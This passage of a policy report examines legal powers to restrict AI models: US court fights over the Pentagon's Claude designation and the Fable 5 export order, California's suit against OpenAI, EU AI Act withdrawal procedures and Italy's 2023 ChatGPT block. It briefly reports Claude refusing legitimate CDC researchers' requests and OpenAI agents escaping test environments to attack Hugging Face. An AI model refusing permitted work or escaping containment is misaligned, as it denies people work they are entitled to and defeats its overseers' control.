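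The difference in wording does not explain everything, because the courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Lin found that he meant to make an example of a critic. Katsas found that he acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that its campaigning for AI regulation played no part. Hegseth made the two designations separately, but in the same week, in the same dispute and on largely the same evidence. It is hard to see how his motive could have been so different in each.

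They also disagreed about notice. The Pentagon had skipped the advance warning that FASCSA normally requires, saying the matter was urgent. Katsas held that any mistake was harmless, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. Under that reasoning, an agency has little incentive to give notice, since it can act first and hold a hearing afterwards before the official who has already decided. The Pentagon's 180-day timetable for removing Claude weakens its claim of urgency.

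The judges also treated the evidence differently. In 2025 Claude refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nobody had suggested malice. Steptoe reports that the Washington majority cited refusals at one agency, probably the same ones, to support the Pentagon's fear that Claude might fail during an operation. The majority asked only whether that fear was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

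Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but the split between the two courts gives Anthropic another argument for a rehearing.

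Both rulings stand. The government cannot enforce the wider ban, but it can still make defence contractors remove Claude from their work for the Pentagon. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in San Francisco since the permanent injunction.

### A customer challenges the Fable 5 order

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June 2026, 11 days after Fable 5 went offline. Anthropic did not join the case and told reporters it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

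Legion is an American company, but some of its software developers are Canadians working from Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion told the court it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral" to building and running its product. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction in the meantime. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The claim that the harm was "existential" could help Legion, because the Washington courts generally treat financial losses as irreparable only if they threaten a company's survival.

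A federal judge can consider these issues only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a real injury that the defendant's conduct caused and a ruling would probably remedy. Legion's injury was clear, because its developers lost access to the model. The government could have argued that Anthropic caused the loss by blocking everyone when the order covered only foreigners, but the order covered Legion's Canadian staff directly, which largely defeats that argument. The judge couldn't have made Anthropic restore Legion's access, because Anthropic was not a party to the case. But Anthropic plainly wanted to restore access, so cancelling the order would almost certainly have been enough. A company with only American staff would have had more difficulty showing causation, although Anthropic had no practical way to separate Americans from foreigners.

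Legion argued that Commerce had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the APA. The export control argument is the strongest, since it is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. IEEPA, the basis for most US sanctions, has an exception for "informational materials" such as books and films, and Legion argued that this covers Fable 5 and its answers, as Harvard Law Review noted. But Commerce's letter had not relied on IEEPA, so this argument mainly guarded against the government switching to another legal basis.

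The APA claim faced a different obstacle, because Congress exempted export-control decisions under the 2018 Act from the APA's provisions on judicial review. Legion could still argue that Commerce had acted wholly outside its powers or breached the Constitution, but judges grant such claims less readily than ordinary APA claims. Because of the exemption, Anthropic would also have had a weaker route to court over Fable 5 than it had over the Pentagon's measures.

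Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, a week after Legion sued to cancel it. No ruling in the case has been reported. Federal courts rule only on live disputes and treat other cases as moot, so the withdrawal left a judge little to decide.

Legion would have had two replies. First, a defendant normally cannot end a case by stopping the conduct unless it shows that the conduct won't resume. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the government's No Fly List even though officials had taken him off it, because they had not shown that they would not put him back. Lutnick expressly kept the right to reimpose the controls on Fable 5, which helps this argument. Second, a court can still hear a dispute that is "capable of repetition, yet evading review", meaning one of a kind that always ends before a court can finish with it. A 19-day order fits that description,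 but Legion would also have to show a reasonable chance that it would be cut off again.

If the case ends as moot, no judge will have decided whether the first US use of export controls to take an AI model offline was lawful. An agency could do the same again by ordering a shutdown, negotiating the changes it wants and withdrawing the order before a court rules.

### Asking a court to order a stop

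Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, which would breach the state's law on unfair business practices. He also alleges that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

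The title of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists what he wants from the court. Abatement means making the defendant remove the cause of a nuisance. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, Bonta told reporters that the court should order OpenAI to stop breaking the law, test and develop its models safely, and pay for its violations. None of these is a request to switch off ChatGPT. But if a judge ordered OpenAI to stop training models in environments that cannot contain them, the company might have to pause training until it satisfied the court.

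California judges may be more willing to grant an early injunction to a public official than federal judges are to grant one to a company. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the state's supreme court held that judges should presume the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant if a public body will probably win and the law it seeks to enforce provides for injunctions. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. OpenAI could argue that delaying its research would cause such harm. It could also argue that an injunction would prevent no harm because it repaired its test environments before it resumed training in October. Bonta would need evidence that the danger continues.

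That evidence has been hard to get. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are allegations, and a judge can order OpenAI to produce more. But Bonta sued four months after the attack, and by then OpenAI had stopped and restarted its training without any court's involvement. The week he sued, a panel advising California's governor proposed letting state officials order an emergency shutdown themselves, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

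In an older case, a court ended the use of an automated system. From 2014, Dutch law let public bodies use SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication) to look for benefit and tax fraud. SyRI combined government records on subjects such as work, taxes, property and debts, compared them with a risk model and flagged people for investigation. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil liberties organisations, a trade union and two well-known writers sued the state in 2018.

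On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so neither the judges nor the people SyRI flagged could check how it worked. The court declared that the legislation had no binding effect, which removed the legal basis for using SyRI, and the government did not appeal.

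The case took about two years, during which the law stayed in force. Stopping SyRI was also easier than stopping a service like Fable 5, because nobody depended on SyRI for work or income. Officials lost one way of choosing whom to investigate but could still look for fraud by other means.

### How well courts make these decisions

Courts are more independent than the other deciders in the cases so far. Lin had no contract with Anthropic and no department to defend, and she could tell a sitting Defense Secretary that he had broken the law. Judges also have to explain their decisions. Anyone can compare the opinions of Lin, Katsas and Henderson and see exactly where they differ, whereas nobody outside the Commerce Department can say what evidence led it to stop Fable 5. Independent judges can still disagree, and Trump nominated both judges in the Washington majority, though a Republican president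 also nominated Henderson, who dissented.

Judges can act only on disputes that people bring to them, and the party best placed to sue may have good reasons not to. Anthropic had the strongest evidence against the Fable 5 order, but it wanted Commerce to lift the order quickly and needed the department's goodwill for later releases, so it negotiated and left a small customer to challenge the order. End users are worse placed to sue. The nurse in the earlier example would probably not know that an order had caused her letter-writing tool to fail, and a lawsuit would cost far more than she had lost.

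Courts can act quickly enough to shorten a suspension. If Anthropic had sued on 12 June and won relief as quickly as it did in March, Fable 5 would have come back on 29 June, one day before Commerce lifted the order anyway. Judges can act faster still by granting a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency injunction, within hours or days, but it is unclear whether they would have done so against an order said to protect national security. Later rulings took longer. The judge who ruled within 17 days took until late August to reach a final decision, and by the time the Washington court ruled, the Pentagon had almost finished removing Claude.

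Courts have some reason to defer to the government on national security. Judges don't know what an intelligence agency knows, and if they wrongly lift an order, other people may suffer the harm. But the judges in Washington deferred on whether a fear was reasonable in a dispute that was largely about a contract. The more officials can rely on deference, the less carefully they need to gather evidence beforehand. Lin also accepted that she owed the government deference. She then looked at whether officials had acted as though they believed what they told the court, which a judge can do without expertise in AI.

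Technical facts are harder for courts to assess. Judges reviewing an agency's decision normally look only at the record the agency had, which was thin in Lin's case. Outsiders can help by filing briefs. Employees of OpenAI and Google did so in the Anthropic litigation, as did former military leaders and 149 former judges, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But a brief cannot replace a test of the model, and outsiders may not have access to a model that is offline. The written finding that the Atlantic Council wants from the government's AI testers would help, because a judge could check whether it supports the order and seal any part that must stay secret.

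When neither side can show the judge how a system works, the result may depend on which side the court holds that against. In The Hague it counted against the state, because the state was keeping the risk model secret. In Washington the judges upheld the designation without proof that Claude would fail in an operation, because a reasonable fear that it might was enough.

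## The EU AI Act's powers to restrict, withdraw and recall

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets out who can take an AI system off the EU market, on what grounds and after what steps. The US Commerce Department had no such procedure when it stopped Fable 5. National authorities oversee most AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. The European Commission, the EU's executive, oversees the general-purpose models that these products often run on, such as GPT and Claude.

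The Commission's powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December it had asked developers for information but had not announced that it was restricting, withdrawing or recalling any model.

### Which rules apply, and from when

An authority can usually stop an AI system only after a rule has been broken, so its power depends on which rules already apply. In July 2026 the EU postponed several of the most important rules through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

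| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, the national procedure for stopping AI systems, and transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
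| 2 December 2027 | Duties for "high-risk" systems in listed fields, such as hiring, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

High-risk systems are those that can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Their makers will have to test them, manage their risks and design them so that humans can oversee them. The EU postponed these duties because the technical standards that makers need were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the duties.

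Until December 2027, a national authority that finds a hiring tool rejecting disabled applicants will have few AI Act rules to enforce against it. The authority could act if the tool did something the Act bans outright, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, and other regulators could use discrimination or data-protection law.

Some hiring tools will be exempt from the new duties even after that date. If a maker has lawfully sold at least one copy of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives makers a reason to launch early and change little, although AI products change so often that many may lose it quickly.

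### Who supervises a system built on its maker's own model

Under *Article 75* of the amended Act, as published by the European Commission, the supervisor of an AI system depends partly on who trained the model inside it. If the same company, or another company in its group, made both the system and the model, the AI Office, the Commission department responsible for AI, is the only supervisor. ChatGPT is an example, since OpenAI makes both the app and the model. The AI Office also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

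National authorities supervise most other AI systems. They also supervise some systems developed by the same company as the underlying model, including those in medical devices and other regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and those provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office this exclusive role because the Commission was already the sole supervisor of general-purpose models. The change prevents 27 authorities from reaching different conclusions about ChatGPT, but it separates supervision of the product from supervision of its users. Suppose OpenAI sold its own hiring tool and a Dutch company used it. The Dutch authority could act against the Dutch company but could not order OpenAI to withdraw the tool. It could ask the AI Office to do so, which would have up to four months to tell the Dutch authority whether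 it intended to act.

### How a national authority stops a system

Every EU member state has market surveillance authorities, which check whether toys, machines and other products are safe. The AI Act gives them the general powers in Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's main law on product checks, including the powers to demand documents, inspect premises and order products off the market. *Article 79* of the Act sets out the procedure for AI systems that put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

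The authority first evaluates whether the system complies with the Act, with no deadline for doing so. If it finds a breach, it must order the maker, or another company responsible for the system, to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, up to 15 working days. The company must act on every copy it has supplied in the EU, so an order from one country can resolve the problem across the EU.

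Regulation 2019/1020 normally gives the company at least 10 working days to comment before the authority issues an order. In urgent cases the authority can act at once, but it must then let the company comment as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

If the company misses the deadline, the authority must provisionally ban, restrict, withdraw or recall the system, but only in its own country. It must notify the Commission and the other member states, and pass on the company's arguments. The other authorities and the Commission then have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries have to restrict the system too.

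If somebody objects to a country's measure against an AI system, *Article 81* gives the European Commission six months from the original notification to decide whether to uphold it. The Commission consults the company and the authority that took the measure. If it upholds the measure, every member state must act against the system. Otherwise, the country must lift the measure. For practices that the Act bans outright, the limits are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the decision.

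The national ban stays in force while the Commission decides, so a country can go without a system for six months because of a ban that wasn't needed. A system that should be stopped can also stay in use for that long in the other 26 countries, unless their authorities act on their own evidence.

Three other articles cover cases that do not fit this procedure. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 82*, an authority can order changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The Commission then reviews the order, with no fixed time limit. Article 80 covers makers who wrongly treat a high-risk system as low-risk, for example by claiming that a hiring tool only sorts files. Article 83 covers missing paperwork, such as the technical file or the CE mark that shows a product meets EU rules. If the maker does not fix the problem, the authority can ban the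 product even if nobody has shown it to be dangerous.

### When makers and users must stop without an order

Article 20 will require the maker of a high-risk system to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately if the maker has reason to think that it breaks the Act. The maker will also have to tell the organisations using the system. If the system also presents a risk, the maker will have to investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

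Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think that using a high-risk system as instructed may put people at risk must suspend use and inform the maker and the authority without undue delay. This is a low threshold, because the deployer needs no proof of harm or even of a breach. Unlike the US rules for federal agencies, the Act makes no exception for a deployer that relies heavily on the system.

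An employer can usually suspend a hiring tool and read applications by hand. But a hospital that has reorganised its emergency department around an AI system for sorting patients may put more people at risk by switching it off. Article 26(5) does not specify how the hospital should weigh that risk against the risk of keeping the system on. These duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

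### An example: a hiring tool that rejects disabled applicants

Suppose a Spanish company launches a hiring tool in January 2028, after the high-risk duties have started. The tool runs on an American developer's general-purpose model. In February a Dutch employer notices that the tool rejects almost everyone who mentions a disability. The Spanish company disputes the finding and keeps selling the tool. The table shows the latest date for each step in a non-urgent case. Two of the time limits come from the Act's rules on reporting serious incidents, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *CHAPTER IX*.

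| Date in 2028 | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | The employer suspends the tool and tells the maker and the Dutch authority | Without undue delay |
| 28 February | The maker reports a serious incident to the authority | 15 days after learning of it |
| 6 March | The authority assesses how serious the risk is and asks the maker to comment | Seven days after the report to take appropriate measures |
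| 21 March | The authority finds a breach and orders the maker to correct or withdraw the tool | At least 10 working days for comments |
| 12 April | The maker has done nothing, so the authority bans the tool in the Netherlands | Up to 15 working days to comply with the order |
| 12 July | If nobody has objected, the other member states must act too | Three months after notification |
| 12 October | If somebody has objected, the Commission must have decided | Six months after notification |

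The employer can stop using the tool on the first day, and the maker could withdraw it across the EU that day. The Dutch ban comes 58 days after the employer noticed the problem, and the rest of the EU may wait five to eight months. If the authority judged the risk serious and urgent, it could act without waiting for comments and order the tool off the market in early March, or earlier if the employer's evidence was strong enough.

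The Dutch authority cannot stop the model. If it has failed to get information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what the Office considers relevant within 30 days. Only the Commission can use the Act to make the developer restrict the model, and it has no deadline for deciding.

The Commission would probably leave the model alone, because the fault may come from the Spanish company's instructions to the model or from the records it used. Thousands of unrelated products may also depend on the same model. If other hiring tools built on the model showed the same bias, the Commission would have a stronger case for examining it. The Spanish company could also complain to the AI Office if it believed that the model's developer had broken its own duties.

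### How the Commission can stop a model

All developers of general-purpose models must document how their models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

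The Commission can start an inquiry on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give reasons, but the Commission does not have to act on it.

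The next step is usually a request for documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks, it can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* lets the European Commission appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or to its source code. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it begins an evaluation.

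Article 93 contains the power to stop a model. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a developer:

- comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk;
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

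The AI Office can hold talks with the developer first. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic got Fable 5 back after making similar commitments.

Article 93 requires the Commission to evaluate a model before asking the developer to reduce a systemic risk, but oddly does not repeat that condition for withdrawal, which is far more drastic. EU law requires public bodies to act proportionately, so judges would probably expect strong evidence for a withdrawal anyway.

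Developers have the same procedural rights as companies facing product-safety orders, including the right to be heard, according to *Article 94* in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act. The Commission must normally give its reasons and allow at least 10 working days for comments, unless the matter is urgent.

A "request" under Article 93 has force because the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply.

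The EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer also normally has about two months to ask the EU's General Court, the lower of its two courts, to annul a Commission decision. The decision stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it, so a developer that wanted to keep selling would need urgent relief, much as Anthropic did in the United States.

### No urgent power over models

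The Commission has no power to suspend a model temporarily while it investigates. EU legislators had already let the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but they included no such power in Articles 90 to 94 of the AI Act.

The Commission could still act fairly quickly by shortening the ordinary steps. On a literal reading of Article 93, it could request a withdrawal within days of an incident, without an evaluation, and hear the developer afterwards. But the developer could refuse and keep the model running while the Commission prepared a fine. Anthropic could not safely refuse in June, because it risked criminal penalties.

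The Commission has stronger powers over a developer's own products. The Omnibus gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises, such as ChatGPT, so it can order a product off the market. It also added daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion. The AI Office could act only if a product broke the rules on systems or itself posed a risk. An order against ChatGPT would not affect other companies' products that use the same model through the API.

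Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Act, said in October that the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that get out of control, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The EU has a wide range of tools, but she did not address how long they take to use. The Commission could act as fast as the Commerce Department did over Fable 5 only if the developer cooperated.

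The slower procedure would also have prevented much of what went wrong in June. Anthropic would have received reasons, and officials would have had a lawful way to test the model before deciding on a long suspension. The procedure suits faults that build up over months, such as poor documentation or weak testing, but it works poorly for a model that attackers are using now, because the damage may be done before the developer's 10 working days are up.

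### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, so he was closer to the companies that received the requests.

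According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training material and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

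Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a "simple" request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. Mondaq describes the requests about models as legally binding, so developers would have been unwise to assume from the title that they could ignore them.

Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the requests followed the incidents in which OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments. When a journalist asked the Commission about those incidents on 11 September, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) noted that the Commission had not publicly linked a recall to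 specific incidents before.

The Commission was also building its own secure environments for testing advanced models and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. The testing environments matter more than the warning, because evaluating a model is the Commission's best way to check a developer's claims.

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab48 reports that the replies concerned safety and security, but Mondaq gives the same number for the copyright requests, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Receiving a request does not mean that a company has broken the law. The Commission has not announced a formal evaluation or a fine under these powers.

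The Commission and national regulators can also act against AI products under other laws. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act over sexual images made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Italy's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, before the AI Act existed.

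### Objections and replies

The powers may not cover the stage when the worst incidents of 2026 happened. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. However, Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

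Her view has some support. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the systemic-risk threshold, and they may learn this during training. The code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed also covers risks that arise before release. But the code is voluntary, and recall is not much use against a model that nobody outside the company has received. The Commission would have a stronger case for asking how a developer contains its models than for ordering it to stop a training run.

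Postponing the high-risk duties weakens the national procedure for longer than the EU planned. The duties will apply 16 months later to hiring tools and similar systems, and may apply later still to those already on sale. The EU argues that enforcing the rules without technical standards would have raised costs and led countries to interpret them differently. That is a fair reason to delay detailed requirements on data and testing, but a less convincing one to delay the duty to suspend a system that appears dangerous, since an employer doesn't need a technical standard to stop using a tool that rejects disabled applicants.

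Staffing is another weakness. The Omnibus requires the Commission to give the AI Office enough money and permanent staff with technical expertise, but this is subject to the EU's normal budget process, so the Office may not get the staff. It now has to supervise the most advanced models as well as products such as ChatGPT.

The Commission also has interests of its own. Virkkunen is responsible both for enforcing the AI Act and for reducing Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Withdrawing an American model would harm a competitor of European developers such as Mistral, and Help Net Security described relations between the Commission and the big American companies as already tense. European businesses that use American models would press the Commission not to act, and their influence may be stronger. The Commission must give reasons and hear the developer, and its decision could be challenged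 in court, so it would be harder to present industrial policy as a safety measure.

The Act has few provisions for the people who would lose the service. Article 93 does not require a notice period for customers or a plan to move them to another model, and any claim for compensation would depend on other law. The Commission could still protect customers by choosing a milder measure, such as closing the model to new customers, which would limit the spread of a fault while existing users found a replacement. That would suit a model with inadequate safeguards better than one that somebody is already using to cause serious harm.

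## Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT

In spring 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, stopped ChatGPT nationwide for four weeks. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Economists have since used the interruption to measure what people lose when an AI service suddenly becomes unavailable.

### From data leak to national block

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to the news agency AGI's report *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI took the service offline and repaired the fault. On 30 March the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed an urgent order under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data.

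The order had several grounds besides the leak, which Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) later restated. They included inaccurate data, because ChatGPT made false statements about real people, and the lack of any age check on a service meant for people over 13. The Garante also found that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models and had not told people it was doing so.

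Stanzione's order covered the "processing" of personal data, which includes almost anything a company does with it, such as storing a user's question. The order did not tell OpenAI to switch ChatGPT off, but OpenAI could not obey it and keep running the service for people in Italy. It blocked internet addresses in Italy on 31 March. If it had ignored the order, the Garante could have fined it up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. OpenAI could comply by checking where a request came from, so ChatGPT's users elsewhere noticed no change. Anthropic, by contrast, had no way to check users' nationality in 2026.

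The Garante had issued a similar order in February against Replika, a companion chatbot, but ChatGPT had far more users. Stanzione acted alone, under a procedure that required the Garante's four-member board to confirm the order within a month or let it lapse (Il Foglio, 2023). The board confirmed it on 8 April. Carlo Blengino, in a message that Benedetto (2023) quoted on a mailing list, objected that the order gave no reasons for such extreme urgency. His objection has merit, because OpenAI had already repaired the leak and the other faults dated from ChatGPT's launch four months earlier. Those faults were continuing, which was a reason to act, but not obviously before the board could meet.

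### What OpenAI had to change

OpenAI asked for a meeting on 3 April, and its executives spoke to the board by video two days later. On 11 April the board set nine conditions, listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April, after which the Garante would suspend its order:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, and show it to users before they signed up (two conditions);
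- let both users and non-users object to the use of their data (two conditions);
- let people correct false information about themselves, or have it deleted if correction was technically impossible;
- stop claiming that its contract with users entitled it to train on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
- ask everyone in Italy to state their age.

The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, and by 31 May it had to send the Garante a plan for checking ages properly, since a child can easily enter a false age on a form.

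ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and gave people across the EU a form to keep their data out of training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. So the order also brought some benefit to people in EU countries where ChatGPT had stayed available.

The Garante had much less leverage over OpenAI once ChatGPT was back. It later accused the company of never running the required information campaign, which was due after the service returned.

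### What the block cost

Three studies used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records public activity by the minute. They compared the change in Italian developers' activity with the change among developers in nearby countries over the same days. If ChatGPT mattered to the Italians' work, their activity should have dropped relative to that of the other developers.

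Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed about 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. They measured output by releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can install. Only about 2.4 per cent of the users published a release on a given day, so the fall is much less dramatic than it sounds. It appeared only among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, and broader measures of coding activity showed no significant change.

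Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which expanded the sample to more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered four working days on each side of the start of the block. Overall output did not change significantly, though Italians closed fewer "issues", the reports of bugs and tasks that developers work through. Less experienced users became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that they could not recognise as faulty, or distracting them.

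*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It tracked 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, the four weeks of the block and four weeks afterwards. Losing ChatGPT cut developers' productivity, measured by new projects, code and proposed changes, by 6.4 per cent, and beginners' productivity fell most. Developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4 per cent. When ChatGPT came back, reviews and discussion of other people's code rose by 9.6 per cent.

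The longer study is the better guide to the effect of a month's suspension, because programming projects take weeks and four days is hardly long enough for a delay to show. But other things can change in one country over four months and affect the result. The loss of about 6 per cent is an average that includes developers who never used ChatGPT, so those who relied on it probably lost more. None of the three studies covers private code, where most commercial programming happens.

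Developers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Kreitmeir and Raschky also list Google's Bard among the tools still available, but Bard did not launch in the EU until July. Many Italians tried to reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a request appear to come from another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index on the first working day of the block. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals users' locations, rose by about 9 per cent that week. Searches don't show how many people succeeded. Many employers forbid VPNs on their machines, so freelancers could probably get round the block more easily than staff at large companies.

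The largest estimate of the damage comes from the stock market. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 others in the EU and Britain of similar size, profitability and industry. It classed firms in information and professional services as highly exposed to generative AI, because ChatGPT can help with many of their staff's tasks. During the block, exposed Italian firms' shares did about 9 per cent worse than the comparison predicted.

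That is far too much to be the value of one month without a chatbot. The shares also did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, so investors may have been worried about future Italian regulation, as the paper suggests, or about something unrelated that affected the same few companies. The calculation gives large companies more weight, which makes the second possibility harder to rule out. The paper found no significant effect on the Italian market as a whole.

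Their evidence on financial analysts is more convincing because it compares people covering the same company. Analysts based in Italy became about 11 per cent less likely to issue a forecast for an Italian firm than analysts elsewhere who covered it. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the version published two years later, concentrates on this result. It adds that the Italian analysts' reports showed fewer signs of AI-written text during the block and that forecasts became less accurate.

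The studies describe ChatGPT when it was four months old. Firms have since built AI into their operations, so a four-week national block of a major model would probably cost far more today.

### The fine and the Rome court

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned, and on 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the 2023 leak to the regulator, establish a legal basis for training, inform people properly and check users' ages. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and the Garante then took the decision off its website.

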